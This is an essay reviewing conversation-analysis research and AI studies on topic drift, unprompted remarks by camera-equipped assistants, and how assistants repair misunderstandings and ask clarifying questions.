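In *On the Organization of Sequences as a Source of “Coherence” in Talk-in-Interaction* (1990), Schegloff disputed the idea that a conversation is coherent because its turns share a topic. He argued that analysts often can't establish the topic of a single sentence, let alone of a long exchange that has changed by small steps. More importantly, a label such as "guns" leaves out what the speakers are doing, for instance asking to borrow one.

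His main example is a 1974 telephone call between two teenagers, Bonnie and Jim. Bonnie asks for a favour and then says, "I was wondering if you'd let me borrow your gun." She means an air gun. Jim, who has several, asks which one, and she says she wants a really long one. When he asks why, she explains that she is miming to a song from *Annie Get Your Gun* in her drama class. Jim asks whether she will do it in front of the whole school, whether she is a good actress, and how she came to be Annie. Bonnie is explaining that everyone in the class has to do a different mime when Jim says, "Yeah, you can use it."

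Jim's reply comes eighty lines of transcript after Bonnie's request. It has almost nothing to do with the sentence before it and doesn't mention a gun, yet Bonnie only checks that he has said yes. She could recognise his answer because her request was still unanswered.

The call also contains the opposite case, a reply that is on topic but fails as an answer. When Jim asks why Bonnie would like a really long gun, she replies that he doesn't have one. Jim is baffled and says "What?" Bonnie had taken his questions and pauses as signs that he was about to refuse, so she responded to a refusal he hadn't made.

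Goodwin's *The negotiation of coherence within conversation* describes a more abrupt change of topic. Some boys are preparing for a sling-shot fight, and Malcolm tells his brother Tony to pick his team. Tony says he won't be ready until half past four. Malcolm answers this refusal by ordering him to clear some papers off the couch at home, and Tony says he has already done it. The chore has nothing to do with sling-shots, but Goodwin argues that the contest over who can give orders holds the exchange together.

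Schegloff accepted that talking about something can be an activity in its own right, and Yang notes that he later described some long stretches of talk as equally well understood by topic. How much weight to give topic therefore depends on what the user is doing. If the user has asked for something, the state of that request is the better guide to what should come next, but in casual chat there may be no request to track, so the connections between subjects matter more.

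Distance in subject matter is therefore a poor test of whether an assistant has drifted. Suppose the assistant answers the question about the egg by asking whether the man lives in the mountains. This is relevant because water boils at a lower temperature there, so the egg will take longer to cook. The sentence about Roman dinners shares more vocabulary with the man's question but contributes nothing to the answer. A program that compared the words or meanings of successive turns could easily flag the question about mountains as drift and miss the sentence about Roman dinners.

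### Small talk that turns into assistance

An assistant can also drift from one kind of talk into another. In *More than Chit-Chat*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2024) looked for this in small talk. Three volunteers held a total of 150 conversations, each at least ten turns long, with ChatGPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and LLaMA-2. Each model had a system prompt to act as a friendly companion who makes casual small talk. Two annotators, who didn't know which turns came from a person, rated each turn for wordiness, tone, specificity and coherence. They also rated how much it gave information, offered help, expressed feelings or opinions, and encouraged the other speaker to talk.

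| Rating | People | Models | Trend in the models' replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wordiness (1–5) | 1.23 | 4.55 | Rose |
| Specificity (1–5) | 1.66 | 4.54 | Rose |
| Coherence (1–5) | 4.56 | 1.88 | Fell |
| Positive tone (1–5) | 2.99 | 3.02 | No clear change |
| Giving information (0–1) | 0.01 | 0.37 | Rose |
| Offering help (0–1) | 0.00 | 0.31 | Rose very slightly |
| Expressing feelings or opinions (0–1) | 0.60 | 0.16 | No clear change |
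| Encouraging the other person (0–1) | 0.40 | 0.16 | Fell |

On average, the models were far from human small talk, and they moved further away as conversations went on. Wordiness and specificity each rose by about a tenth of a point per response, and coherence fell at the same rate. Offers of help increased only slightly.

Ramnauth and colleagues describe the trend as the model forgetting the system prompt. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. A model may copy the length of its own earlier replies, or the conversation may reach subjects that need more detail. Some of these conversations moved on to career planning and personal philosophy.

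The volunteers' comments help explain their ratings, and they describe three problems that a single coherence score would not distinguish. One model nearly closed the conversation by ending a reply with an offer of further help and good wishes for a hiking trip, and the volunteer didn't know how to carry on without forcing it. Another started several topics at once, asking so many questions about learning the piano in one reply that the volunteer lost track. A third kept asking about someone's stress at work without giving them an easy way off the topic, and the person felt that it was leading them down a rabbit hole.

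To correct the drift, the researchers added a second copy of GPT-3.5, the observer, which checked each reply's length, tone, specificity and coherence, and looked for words associated with assistance, such as "help" and "information". If a reply strayed a little, the observer let it through and sent the speaking model a corrective instruction for later turns. It could make the model rewrite a reply that strayed far, up to three times. In 50 new conversations, the observer sent a corrective instruction after 42.4% of the model's 250 replies and required a rewrite of 5.6%.

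The corrected replies were closer to the volunteers' own on all four criteria, and less erratic. The researchers then ran both versions on Jibo, a small robot, and had 25 people hold three conversations with each version. Twenty-one complained about the content of the uncorrected replies. One said the robot "only cared about giving me help", even when the participant was talking about personal interests. Twenty-three praised the corrected version as relevant, natural or human-like. Another 100 people watched videos of both versions and rated them on ten-point scales. The corrected robot scored 1.84 points higher for casualness and 1.01 points higher for responsiveness.

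These results show that correction during a conversation can work, but not which part of it worked. The observer shortened the replies and changed their content, and the study didn't test a length limit alone. It also compared the two versions over whole conversations, without reporting whether the corrected replies still got worse from turn to turn. The ratings may also have influenced one another, since people who noticed the robot's pauses called them awkward in the uncorrected version and thoughtful in the corrected one.

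The models are now several generations old, and the target was specific to small talk. Someone who asks about an egg wants information, and an observer that penalised giving it would make the assistant worse. A similar observer for practical questions would have to check whether the user's request was still open, which none of the four criteria measures.

In a later paper, *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026), Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati argue that developers too often judge safety one reply at a time, because an assistant can drift into an unsuitable role through replies that each look acceptable. A tutor, for example, may begin with explanations at the right level and then become too advanced or repetitive. A system prompt sets the starting conditions but can't intervene later, so they recommend a separate monitor that follows the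 whole interaction. They acknowledge that such a monitor can't give absolute guarantees, partly because social norms are hard to turn into checks a program can run.

Long conversations can also make a model worse at its task. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues took instructions that a model could follow when given in one message, and had a simulated user reveal them a piece at a time (*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, 2025). Performance fell by an average of 39% across six kinds of task. The models tended to guess at missing details, attempt a full answer too early and then rely on it too heavily. This is almost the reverse of topic drift, because the model sticks to its earlier words when the user has moved on.

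### Three different failures

When a user complains that an assistant "went off topic", the assistant may have left a request unfinished, stayed on the old topic after the user moved to a new one, or returned to a topic the user had closed. A developer needs to know which, because fixing one of these problems can make another worse.

A request is unfinished until the assistant provides what the user asked for or explains why it can't. If a user asks how long to boil an egg and gets a paragraph about hens, the request is unfinished even if the user enjoys the paragraph. An assistant can also leave a request unfinished while staying on topic, for example by explaining how heat sets egg white without saying when to take the egg out.

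A question from the assistant also leaves the request open, but it may be necessary. Jim couldn't lend Bonnie the right gun without knowing which one she wanted. He had less need to ask about her acting, but he was a friend deciding whether to do her a favour. An assistant has no comparable reason to ask the man whether he is a good cook before telling him to wait six minutes.

An assistant refuses to follow when the user moves to a new subject and it carries on with the old one. Users shouldn't have to announce the change. Lesley's mother moved from cushion covers to teaching just by asking a question, and Lesley answered it. A developer who tried to prevent drift by telling a model to stick to the original subject would encourage this failure. An airline's bookings-only assistant may have to decline a question about eggs, but by declining it at least responds to the change.

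Sometimes the assistant has good reason to mention the old subject. If someone getting help with cooking asks about the weather while their pan is boiling dry, the assistant can warn them about the pan and then give the forecast. It fails if it leaves the new question unanswered.

Returning to a closed topic is harder to judge, because the assistant first has to recognise that the user has closed it. According to the research that Yang reviews, people wind a topic down with brief acknowledgements, summaries and general assessments such as "how lovely", but the topic is closed only when they move on. "Okay" may just mean that the user is listening. "Great, thanks", followed by a question about something else, is much stronger evidence that the user has finished with the topic.

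Carrie went back to her letter although Skip seemed ready to leave the subject, and few people would fault her for it. Her news mattered to her, and friends have an equal right to choose what they talk about. An assistant has no personal news to share about boiling eggs, but it has a reason to return to the subject if it discovers that it gave the man the wrong boiling time, or if he had asked it to tell him when the time was up.

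### Coding a conversation turn by turn

The following invented conversation contains all three failures. To code it, an annotator tracks which requests are open, who introduced the current topic, and whether the other party took it up.

| Turn | What happens | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The man asks how long to soft-boil an egg. | Opens the egg request |
| 2 | The assistant asks how big the egg is. | Necessary question; egg request still open |
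| 3 | He says that it's large and came from his sister's hens. | Answers the question |
| 4 | The assistant says that hens suit small gardens and recommends a breed. | Topic drift, touched off by "hens"; egg request unfinished |
| 5 | He says, "Right. So how long?" | Passes over the hens and pursues the egg request |
| 6 | The assistant says six and a half minutes. | Completes the egg request |
| 7 | He says, "Thanks. By the way, is the chemist open today?" | Closes the egg topic; marked change; opens the chemist request |
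| 8 | The assistant says that cold water will stop the yolk from setting. | Fails to follow the user's change; chemist request unanswered |
| 9 | He says, "The chemist?" | Pursues the chemist request |
| 10 | The assistant says that it's open until six. | Completes the chemist request |
| 11 | He says, "Great, I'll go after lunch." | Closes the chemist topic |
| 12 | The assistant says that eggs make a good lunch and offers a recipe. | Returns to the closed egg topic, touched off by "lunch" |

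The annotator has to read turn 5 to finish coding turn 4. If the man had asked there which breed lays the most eggs, turn 4 would no longer count as drift, but his first question would still be unanswered, so drift and the unfinished request need separate codes.

Turn 8 shows that the position of advice matters. The advice about cold water is sound and would have improved the answer at turn 6, but at turn 8 it replaces an answer about the chemist. If the assistant had said that the chemist was open until six and then added the advice, an annotator would have had little to object to.

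Annotators may disagree about turn 12. The man has mentioned lunch, so the offer relates somewhat to what he said, and a friend might well make it. But he thanked the assistant for the boiling time five turns earlier and has asked nothing about food since. The conversation ends there, so we can't tell how he took the offer.

A program that measured only subject matter would do badly here. If it compared each of the assistant's replies with the man's opening question, it would probably flag turn 10, which is correct but about a chemist, and pass turns 8 and 12, which are about eggs. If it compared each reply with his latest message instead, it would do better on turn 8 but could pass turn 4, because he had just mentioned hens, and turn 12, because he had just mentioned lunch. To catch all three failures, the program would have to track what the man had asked for and what he had finished with.

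## Remarks about what the assistant can see or hear

The assistant that praised the man's jumper before telling him how to boil an egg also changed the subject, but it took the new subject from his camera, not from his question. People often take subjects from their surroundings too. Bergmann argues that every conversation has a standing tendency to turn to things the participants can see, hear or smell, which he calls local sensitivity. Someone describing a holiday still notices a smell of smoke, so something in the room can always become the next topic.

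### How people use their surroundings

In one of Bergmann's recordings, a man tells his family about a television report on people who relabelled shirts to avoid import duty, and finishes by saying that they made a killing. Less than a second later his sister says, "Look how the cat is sleeping", and their mother agrees that she has never seen the cat lie like that. In another recording, a budgerigar flies across the table while a family is discussing a football coach's drinking. They call to the bird, then debate whether a creature that lives on grain can be a gourmet.

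People also remark on things that are less noticeable than the bird and have been there all along. In a third recording, two people talk on and off about household jobs. After 16 seconds of silence, one says that the other's shoes look nice, which leads to talk about brushes, hiking boots and how busy the weekend was. Then, after a 14-second silence, the same speaker praises the other's sweater. The other person answers only "mm huh", and neither speaks again for 90 seconds.

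A local remark can therefore restart a conversation, though it doesn't always succeed. According to Bergmann, hearers usually work out why a speaker said something from the preceding talk. After a long silence they can't, but they can understand a remark about the cat by looking at the cat. He compares the local remark to first gear, because it gets talk moving and the subject then changes quickly. At one family dinner, a comment about garlic leads to one about carrots. Carrots are supposed to be good for the eyes, so the talk moves to a prescription for glasses and then to an optician's idea for respraying some old frames.

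The surroundings are equally useful to people who have just met. In *Topical talk, ritual and the social organization of relationships*, Maynard and Zimmerman (1984) asked pairs of people to get to know each other or warm up for a debate. Both strangers and acquaintances started conversations by referring to the setting, which the researchers call setting talk. Strangers also used pre-topical sequences, in which each found out what the other did and which social categories they belonged to. Setting talk doesn't require this information because both people can already see the room.

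Bergmann adds that a local remark briefly puts people on the same footing. Two passengers on a slow train both have to put up with it, whatever their differences. He thinks such remarks always involve some of what Malinowski called phatic communion, and that people can also use them to escape an argument that has become too serious.

Some kinds of talk allow local remarks much more freely than others. At one extreme, Bergmann cites a study of old men in a small American town who sat on benches overlooking the square and gossiped about whoever came into view. At the other are court hearings, seminars and medical consultations, which have an official purpose. If a window cleaner appears during a trial, people may watch him, but they are expected to keep to the case. Courts and universities also ban pets, which Bergmann interprets as a precaution against distraction. In an emergency, however,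 anyone may interrupt.

### When a local remark fits

The remark about the cat came after a story had ended, and the one about the sweater came when nobody was talking. Neither displaced an answer. If the mother had just asked whether the police had caught the shirt dealers, the cat would have been an interruption. The table applies this reasoning to invented moments in the kitchen:

| Moment | Remark by the assistant | Does it fit? |
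|---|---|---|
| The man has just asked how long to boil an egg | "I love that green jumper." | No, because his question is still open |
| The same moment | "That's a goose egg, so it needs longer." | Yes, because it is part of the answer |
| The assistant is explaining how to peel the egg | "Your pan is boiling over." | Yes, because the matter is urgent |
| The two are chatting and a topic has run out | "Is that a guitar behind you?" | Probably, because nothing is waiting for an answer |
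| He has thanked the assistant and gone quiet | "Is that a guitar behind you?" | Doubtful, because he may have finished talking |

The last two cases differ only in whether the man still wants company. People who share a room can each restart a conversation, but recordings of families can't show whether users want an assistant to be able to do so too. A developer could reasonably allow more remarks about the surroundings in a companion for someone who lives alone than in a cooking assistant.

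What the user can perceive also matters. A sighted man learns little from hearing that his jumper is green, except that the camera works, but he would need to hear about smoke behind him. A blind user might learn something from either remark but would find it harder to check.

### What happens when a model has a camera

The studies of models with cameras mostly report what the researchers noticed, without counts. In *The World According to a Social Robot* (Sievers, 2026), a person talked to Pepper, a humanoid robot, in five everyday settings. The robot's camera took a picture every four seconds. Whenever the person spoke, the program sent the words and the latest picture to Pixtral 12B, a vision-language model, which accepts images and text.

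Pepper made several remarks about what it could see, as people do. It asked someone sitting in front of a bookshelf whether they liked reading, and commented on the words on someone's T-shirt. Sievers felt that such remarks brought the machine closer to the human world. But the system prompt included an instruction to focus on the person's activity or accessories, so the remarks don't show what the model would have done without it.

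The robot Pepper sometimes described the entire scene when the person had asked about only one detail. Its prompt explicitly prohibited description, and also required brief comments that didn't repeat details already mentioned. The instructions therefore didn't fully suppress the model's tendency to describe pictures. Sievers doesn't report how often this happened.

Blind people make a similar complaint about tools that describe their surroundings. *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (Sakib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with six blind and low-vision people who used such tools. Participants were repeatedly frustrated by what the paper calls "Whole Scene Bias", the tendency to describe everything in view when the user wants to know about one thing. One participant, who wanted a specific item, said, "I don't need to know there's a table there." Another wanted a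 short description first, with the option of asking for more.

These users had asked for a description, whereas the remark about the jumper was unprompted. In both cases, though, the assistant mentioned something because it was visible, regardless of whether the user needed it. The extra detail also inconveniences a blind listener more than it does a reader, because someone using speech can't glance past the table to find the item.

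A model may also have a picture but be unable to use it to decide how to act. *Can Agents Read the Room?* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models by having them play characters in 240 scenes from the sitcom *Friends*, with synthetic images of the group and of each character. In one scene, Chandler says he is fine but looks miserable, and a good reply from Monica would respond to his expression. Three language models, including one of the seven tested, judged the performances. The average score for staying in character was about 94 out of 100. The average for adjusting to what the other characters said and showed was only 31 when the models worked directly from the pictures.

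That score rose to 50 when the models first described the pictures in words. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it rose from 34 to 72. An assistant might therefore choose its remarks better if it first wrote a private description of the scene, as long as it didn't read the description aloud. However, the test measured whether models adapted to visible cues and didn't count irrelevant remarks.

### The search for a stain

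A developer could stop assistants from remarking on too much by telling them to ignore the camera unless the user asked about it, but *(Computer) Vision in Action* (Rudaz, Nino Carreras and colleagues, 2026) shows that this rule would have drawbacks. The researchers filmed a blind woman they call Laura, who had spilled liquid on her bed and wanted to know whether it had stained the blanket. She first used ChatGPT's voice mode with her phone's camera on. When that failed, she used the app Be My Eyes to call a sighted volunteer, whom the researchers call Morgan.

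With ChatGPT, Laura had to organise the whole search. She pointed the phone at part of the bed, moved some clothes out of the way, asked what the assistant could see and held the phone still while it answered. At one point it said the area looked clean and she was good to go. It never asked her to change the angle or suggested where to look next. She moved the phone and asked again, and went through this cycle four times.

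Morgan couldn't see the stain at first either. When Laura's hand came into view, Morgan told her to feel around, then interrupted herself to ask Laura to wait and back up a little. She had Laura touch the phone's camera and then the bed directly beneath it, so that both of them knew which part of the bed the camera was showing. Then she asked Laura to move her hand to the right, and said "right there" as it reached the stain. Laura scratched the place, and Morgan confirmed that there was a little spot.

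Several of Morgan's most useful remarks were responses to something that had just appeared on the screen, but ChatGPT spoke only after Laura had spoken. Rudaz and colleagues attribute this to how current voice agents take turns. The software waits for the user to speak and then fall silent, so a change in the picture can't by itself prompt the agent to speak.

When Laura asked, ChatGPT said that the blanket looked clean, so it may have failed to detect the stain rather than seen it and kept quiet. The study also analyses just one search with each helper, and Morgan's came second, after Laura had cleared some of the clothes. Still, ChatGPT could have asked for a better view without having seen any stain.

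This and Pepper's unwanted descriptions suggest that the fault lies in which remarks an assistant makes and when. Telling Pepper to say less about the picture might have improved its answers, but the same instruction would not have helped Laura. She needed more remarks about what the camera showed, when they could guide her hand.

More initiative has its own risks. Rudaz and colleagues point out that anyone who remarks on something in a room also decides that it deserves attention, and that blind users have fewer ways to challenge a machine's choice. They ask whether an assistant should stay silent about the look of someone's home but speak up about a fast-approaching car. That seems a sensible starting point, although the stain was no emergency and remarks about the blanket were still welcome, because Laura had asked for help finding the stain.

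### Possible causes

Of the possible causes of unprompted local remarks, prompts have the most direct evidence. In *I Was Blind but Now I See*, Abbo and Belpaeme (2023) built an early system that connected GPT-4 to a Furhat robot, which has an animated face. They instructed the model to act as a friendly kid and to try to open with a remark about the person's clothes or accessories. When someone stood at the front door in a bright rain jacket, the robot asked whether it was raining. The instruction describes almost exactly what the egg assistant did with the jumper. But neither this study nor Sievers's ran the same conversation without the instruction, so they can't show how many remarks it added.

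Researchers who build social robots often want such remarks. Janssens and Belpaeme (2025), in *Towards Multimodal Social Conversations with Robots*, propose that a robot should be able to refer to a user's mug or the band on a T-shirt "where appropriate". They cite earlier work on generating conversation starters from pictures, including a paper whose title includes "cool glasses, where did you get them?" That could be a good opening from a companion robot to someone who has just sat down, much like strangers' remarks about their surroundings. The same opening is a nuisance from an assistant whose user has begun with a question.

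The way a program supplies pictures may also affect how much the assistant talks about them. Abbo and Belpaeme got satisfactory replies when they sent a picture every five seconds, but when they sent pictures only as the user spoke, the replies became "extremely focused on the image". This is the only case in these studies where someone changed one part of the system and saw more talk about the picture, but the trial was informal and had no measurements. Perhaps the model treated each picture as something the user had sent for comment. Janssens and Belpaeme note that developers generally design vision-language models to answer questions about an image in a chat message. Pepper's program also attached a single picture to whatever the person said, which might partly explain the robot's descriptions.

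Training on captions is a plausible cause of these remarks, but the evidence is indirect. Captions describe pictures, so a model trained on many of them may describe an image whenever it receives one. In 2023 Abbo and Belpaeme reported that vision-language models tended to describe pictures in detail when they should have used them as context, and that they lost track of the conversation. This is consistent with caption training, but the researchers didn't compare models with and without it.

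Invented dialogues could teach the habit more directly. Royer, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Speech Models*, needed spoken conversations about images to train their model MoshiVis, but few existed. They gave an image's caption to two language models and had one question the other about the image. Each dialogue began with a general question, such as what was in the image, and a description a few sentences long. It then continued for 8 to 16 rounds of questions and answers about the same image. A model trained only on these dialogues would have no examples in which the image was irrelevant to the conversation.

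Royer and colleagues anticipated this problem and tried two remedies. They joined some of the image dialogues to conversations on unrelated subjects, so that the model had examples of changing the subject to and from the image. They also added a gate, a small network that controls how much image information reaches the rest of the model. When the gate is at zero, the model behaves as if it had no image.

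To test the remedies, they placed a conversation about an image before questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and unrelated conversations before requests to caption an image. Both remedies reduced the drop in the model's scores after the change of subject. This is direct evidence that the mix of training dialogues affects how well a model can move from discussing an image to an unrelated task. It isn't evidence about unprompted remarks, because a model can answer a history question correctly and still make an irrelevant remark about the user's curtains.

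A judge comparing two replies may prefer the one that mentions the jumper because it shows that the assistant can see, but none of these studies tested this. Sievers's pleasure at hearing the robot refer to clothing makes it plausible. Janssens and Belpaeme suggest evaluating robots both by preference ratings and by whether their references to visible things are correct. A judge who counts correct references could easily favour a reply that contains more of them, though this is still a guess.

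### An experiment with the camera

The missing experiment would run the same dialogue with the camera on, with it off, and with it showing a different scene. The user's words and the assistant's earlier replies would be identical in all three conditions, and the model would write only the next reply. Otherwise one early comment about the jumper could lead to several more. Suppose that the man asks about his egg and the assistant compliments his green jumper:

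| Camera | What it shows | What the compliment would indicate |
|---|---|---|
| On | The man in his kitchen, in a green jumper | The assistant may have used the picture |
| Off | Nothing | The assistant is guessing or repeating a formula |
| Another scene | A man in a white shirt in a different kitchen | The assistant is ignoring the picture |

The replacement should be another kitchen with about as many things to remark on. If the camera showed an office while the man talked about boiling water, the assistant would have good reason to mention the mismatch. In the "off" condition, the researcher should remove any mention of a camera from the prompt or count comments about the missing picture separately. When a fault left Abbo and Belpaeme's system without pictures, it said it wasn't receiving any, and when something blocked the camera, it suggested turning on the lights.

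A local remark would count as unprompted if the user hadn't raised the subject and the reply didn't need it. "That's a goose egg" wouldn't count if the type of egg changed the cooking time. The annotators should first mark the remarks without knowing the condition, then check them against the pictures. They should also count remarks about a setting the model can only have guessed, such as "Your kitchen must smell wonderful." The same design would work for sound, with a dog barking in one recording, a different noise in another and silence in a third. The studies described here provide almost no evidence about unprompted remarks on noises.

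The researcher would then repeat the experiment on checkpoints from each stage of training. Many developers add vision to an existing language model, so the comparison would start with the first checkpoint that accepts images, ideally straight after caption training, and continue through dialogue fine-tuning and preference training. The researcher should also test every checkpoint on the dialogues with and without an instruction to mention what it sees.

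Suppose that, without that instruction, the incidence of local remarks rises during preference training from 12% to 30% with the camera on, and from 2% to 8% with it off. The increases are 18 and 6 percentage points, so 12 points of the camera-on increase depend on having a picture. The other 6 points would mean that preference training had made the model more likely to comment on the setting even when it could see nothing. About 200 separate dialogues per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between incidences of 10% and 20% at the 5% significance level.

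If researchers counted only unwanted remarks, an assistant that never mentioned anything would get a perfect score. Some dialogues should therefore include an event that the user needs to hear about, such as a pan boiling over or a stain coming into view during a search. The researchers would record whether and how soon the assistant mentioned it. In a separate run, the user would ask directly whether there was a stain. The answer would distinguish an assistant that can see the stain but doesn't mention it at the right time from one that can't see it, which Laura's search could not do.

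A smaller test would examine the ratings. The researcher would take a sound answer about the egg and write two openings for it, "I love that green jumper" and "I love a good boiled egg." Both are friendly and about equally long, but only the first depends on the picture. People and reward models that can process images would then compare the two versions, with the man's picture in view. The researcher should repeat this with many other pairs, because a preference in one pair might only reflect a liking for jumpers. If judges consistently preferred the openings that depended on the picture, and lost that preference when the picture showed something else, they would be rewarding the assistant for showing that it can see.

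## How misunderstandings get repaired

Morgan asked Laura to wait and back up the phone a little so that a problem with seeing wouldn't lead to a wrong answer. Similar problems with speaking, hearing and understanding are common in conversation, and conversation analysts call the practices for dealing with them "repair". When an assistant misunderstands a user, the user needs a corrected answer, but the assistant can easily give a stock apology instead.

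### Who signals the trouble and who fixes it

Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks (1977), in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*, preferred the word "repair" to "correction" because much of it involves no mistake. Someone who stops to search for a name has said nothing wrong. People also let plain errors pass. The three researchers separated signalling the trouble from fixing it, because different people can do the two jobs:

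| Who signals the trouble | Who fixes it | Example from the recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Speaker | Someone says "this year", then "I mean this quarter". |
| Listener | Speaker | Dan says that Al is here today. Roger asks "He is?", and Dan answers "Well he was." |
| Speaker | Listener | Someone can't think of Watts's first name, and the listener supplies "Dan". |
| Listener | Listener | Someone says a group was "playing around", and the listener says "fooling around". |

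Speakers fix most problems in their own speech, partly because they get the first chance, either mid-sentence or just after finishing. Listeners rarely interrupt to point out a problem, and they often pause briefly first, which gives the speaker more time to fix it. In one recording of a children's game, Steven counts "six, eleven, eight, nine, ten", and Susan waits until he reaches ten before she questions the eleven.

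Listeners usually just point to a problem and let the speaker fix it. When Ken said that someone liked "that waiter over there", Al said "Wait-er?", and Ken replied, "Waitress, sorry." Al evidently knew the right word but left Ken to say it. Schegloff and colleagues call this a preference for self-correction, where "preference" means a pattern in how people organise their turns, not a wish. They also point out that a listener who understands a remark well enough to correct it understands it well enough to respond, and so should normally respond. An outright correction tends to sound like disagreement, so people soften it, as in "You mean narrow?" Adults seem to correct children more freely.

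An assistant can follow the same principle. If a man types "how long do I boil an eg", the assistant can tell him the time without correcting his spelling. But if he says that a soft yolk takes twenty minutes, the assistant has to correct him to give a useful answer.

### From "huh?" to a proposed understanding

A listener can signal a problem more or less exactly. "Huh?" shows only that there is a problem. "Who?" or "All the what?" picks out a part of what was said, repeating a phrase picks it out more exactly, and "You mean X?" offers a solution. People who need several attempts tend to use increasingly exact signals. In one of the 1977 examples, a listener trying to find out where someone's cousin teaches asks "Where?", then "Columbia?", then "You mean Manhattan?"

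Most of those recordings were American. In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) looked for the same system in informal conversation in 12 languages, including Mandarin, Siwu from Ghana and Argentine Sign Language. In 48.5 hours of video, they found 2,053 cases of a listener signalling trouble, about one every 1.4 minutes. On average across the languages, three kinds of signal made up about 92% of cases: an open request ("Huh?"), a request about one part ("Who?") and a proposed understanding for the speaker to confirm ("She had a boy?").

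People chose the most specific signal they could. The estimated chance that a signal would be an open request was 39% in ordinary conditions, but 78% after noise and 76% when the listener was busy with something else. If an open request failed, the chance that the next attempt would also be open was only 17%. A specific signal takes the listener more effort but saves the speaker from repeating everything. As a result, the signal and the fix together were on average only about as long as the remark that caused the trouble.

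The speakers were friends and families, who may tolerate more interruption than someone using an assistant. The pattern still gives a reason to prefer "Soft or hard?" to "Could you please clarify your request?", which, like "Huh?", is an open request that doesn't identify what was unclear. A text assistant has the user's exact words, so an open request is hard to justify unless the message is garbled. A voice assistant may have missed something. *Pardon?* (2026) tests this case by masking parts of recorded questions. The model should signal the trouble if the missing words are essential. Otherwise it should answer, and a request for clarification counts as a failure.

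### Correcting a wrong reply

Sometimes neither person notices a misunderstanding until the reply. The first speaker can then correct it in the third turn, before anything more depends on it. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) explains this process, which Schegloff described in 1992 as third-position repair. In one of the 1977 recordings, Annie asks which ones are closed and which are open, and Zebrach starts pointing at a map of shelters or something similar. She says, "I don't mean on the shelters, I mean on the roads," and he answers, "Oh."

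Users repair a misunderstanding when they write "No, I meant…" The correction applies to the original request, so the rest of it still stands. If a man asks for a quick egg recipe for two and then writes "No, I meant without cheese", he still wants it quick and for two. *NC-Bench* (2026), a test of conversational competence, therefore checks whether a model redoes the original request instead of treating the correction as a new request. It also includes "never mind", which means the user no longer needs an answer.

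Chatbot users do a lot of the repair themselves. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) examined English conversations from two services that used OpenAI's models, and a third set in which a person played the assistant. They used GPT-4o-mini to label each turn. It labelled 23% of users' turns with the chatbots as corrections or rephrasings, compared with 7% with the human assistants. Among people who used one of the services more than once, about one session in ten restarted a request from the previous half hour.

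In the same study, chatbots and the people who played the assistant each asked for clarification in 2% of their turns. Users asked in 6%, and the study concludes from this that models ask a third as often as people, but users and assistants have different jobs. The chatbots differed more from the human assistants in how much they said, giving more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of turns, compared with 5%. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that only making chatbots ask more often would leave much of the problem in place.

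### Preference training and clarifying questions

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) offers the most direct evidence that preference training changes how a model converses. The study used 100 conversations from each of three collections, on emotional support, language teaching and persuasion. At each of the expert's turns, a model wrote the next message based on the conversation so far. GPT-4 then classified the human and model messages. In the emotional support conversations, people asked a clarifying question in 3.05% of turns and GPT-3.5 never did. People also asked more follow-up questions, which seek further information rather than clarify what the other person meant. They did so in 27.9% of turns, compared with 10.8% for GPT-3.5.

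The researchers wanted to know whether models asked at the same moments as people, and for this they used Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of turns on which the model and the person agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1. If each asks on 3% of turns, at unrelated moments, they will agree on about 94% of turns because neither asks on most turns, but κ will be 0.

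To isolate the effect of training, they compared versions of Llama 7B, a small open model, on the emotional support conversations:

| Version | Clarifying questions (% of turns) | Agreement with people on when to clarify (κ) | Follow-up questions (% of turns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.01 | 0.14 | 15.6 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 2.24 | 0.14 | 15.2 |
| After fine-tuning and DPO | 2.11 | 0.05 | 11.2 |
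| After fine-tuning and PPO | 2.58 | 0.07 | 12.1 |

Preference training hardly changed how often the model asked clarifying questions, and after PPO the rate was slightly higher. But the model's timing got worse, and it asked between a fifth and a quarter fewer follow-up questions.

The researchers also trained another small model, Mistral 7B, and saved ten checkpoints at each stage. Agreement with people showed no trend during supervised fine-tuning but fell steadily during DPO, with a correlation of −0.78 between the amount of training and agreement on when to clarify. The preference data may explain the fall, since only 13.8% of the preferred replies contained a question of any kind, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones.

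The result is good evidence that preference training can change when a model asks clarifying questions, but it doesn't reliably show how large the effect is in current assistants. Both models had only about seven billion parameters, and the training comparisons covered only one kind of conversation, in English, between crowd workers. People asked roughly 34 clarifying questions in the whole emotional support sample, so a few cases could shift κ considerably. For Mistral, the uncertainty around the final agreement figures is larger than the figures themselves. Human agreement is also modest. When pairs of therapists and counsellors independently wrote the next message, their κ for clarifying was 0.48, based on only four questions.

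Assistants may guess what a user means instead of asking because raters judge a single reply. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that raters prefer a complete answer based on a guess to a question because they never see what the question would have led to. The paper's method therefore scores each reply by its outcome one exchange later. Suppose ten people ask how long to boil an egg, and six want it soft and four hard. The answer "six minutes" serves only the six. A question about which they want can serve all ten, so it scores higher. If all ten want it soft, the two replies tie, and the method favours the direct answer because it saves a turn.

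Three models of seven or eight billion parameters did better when trained in this way than when trained on ratings of single replies. They scored 4–5% higher on a measure of whether users got the answers they wanted, and they were slightly better at judging when to ask a question. This shows that developers can reward useful questions without rewarding every question. However, another model played the users, and the questions all had short factual answers, so the method still needs testing on requests such as writing a cover letter.

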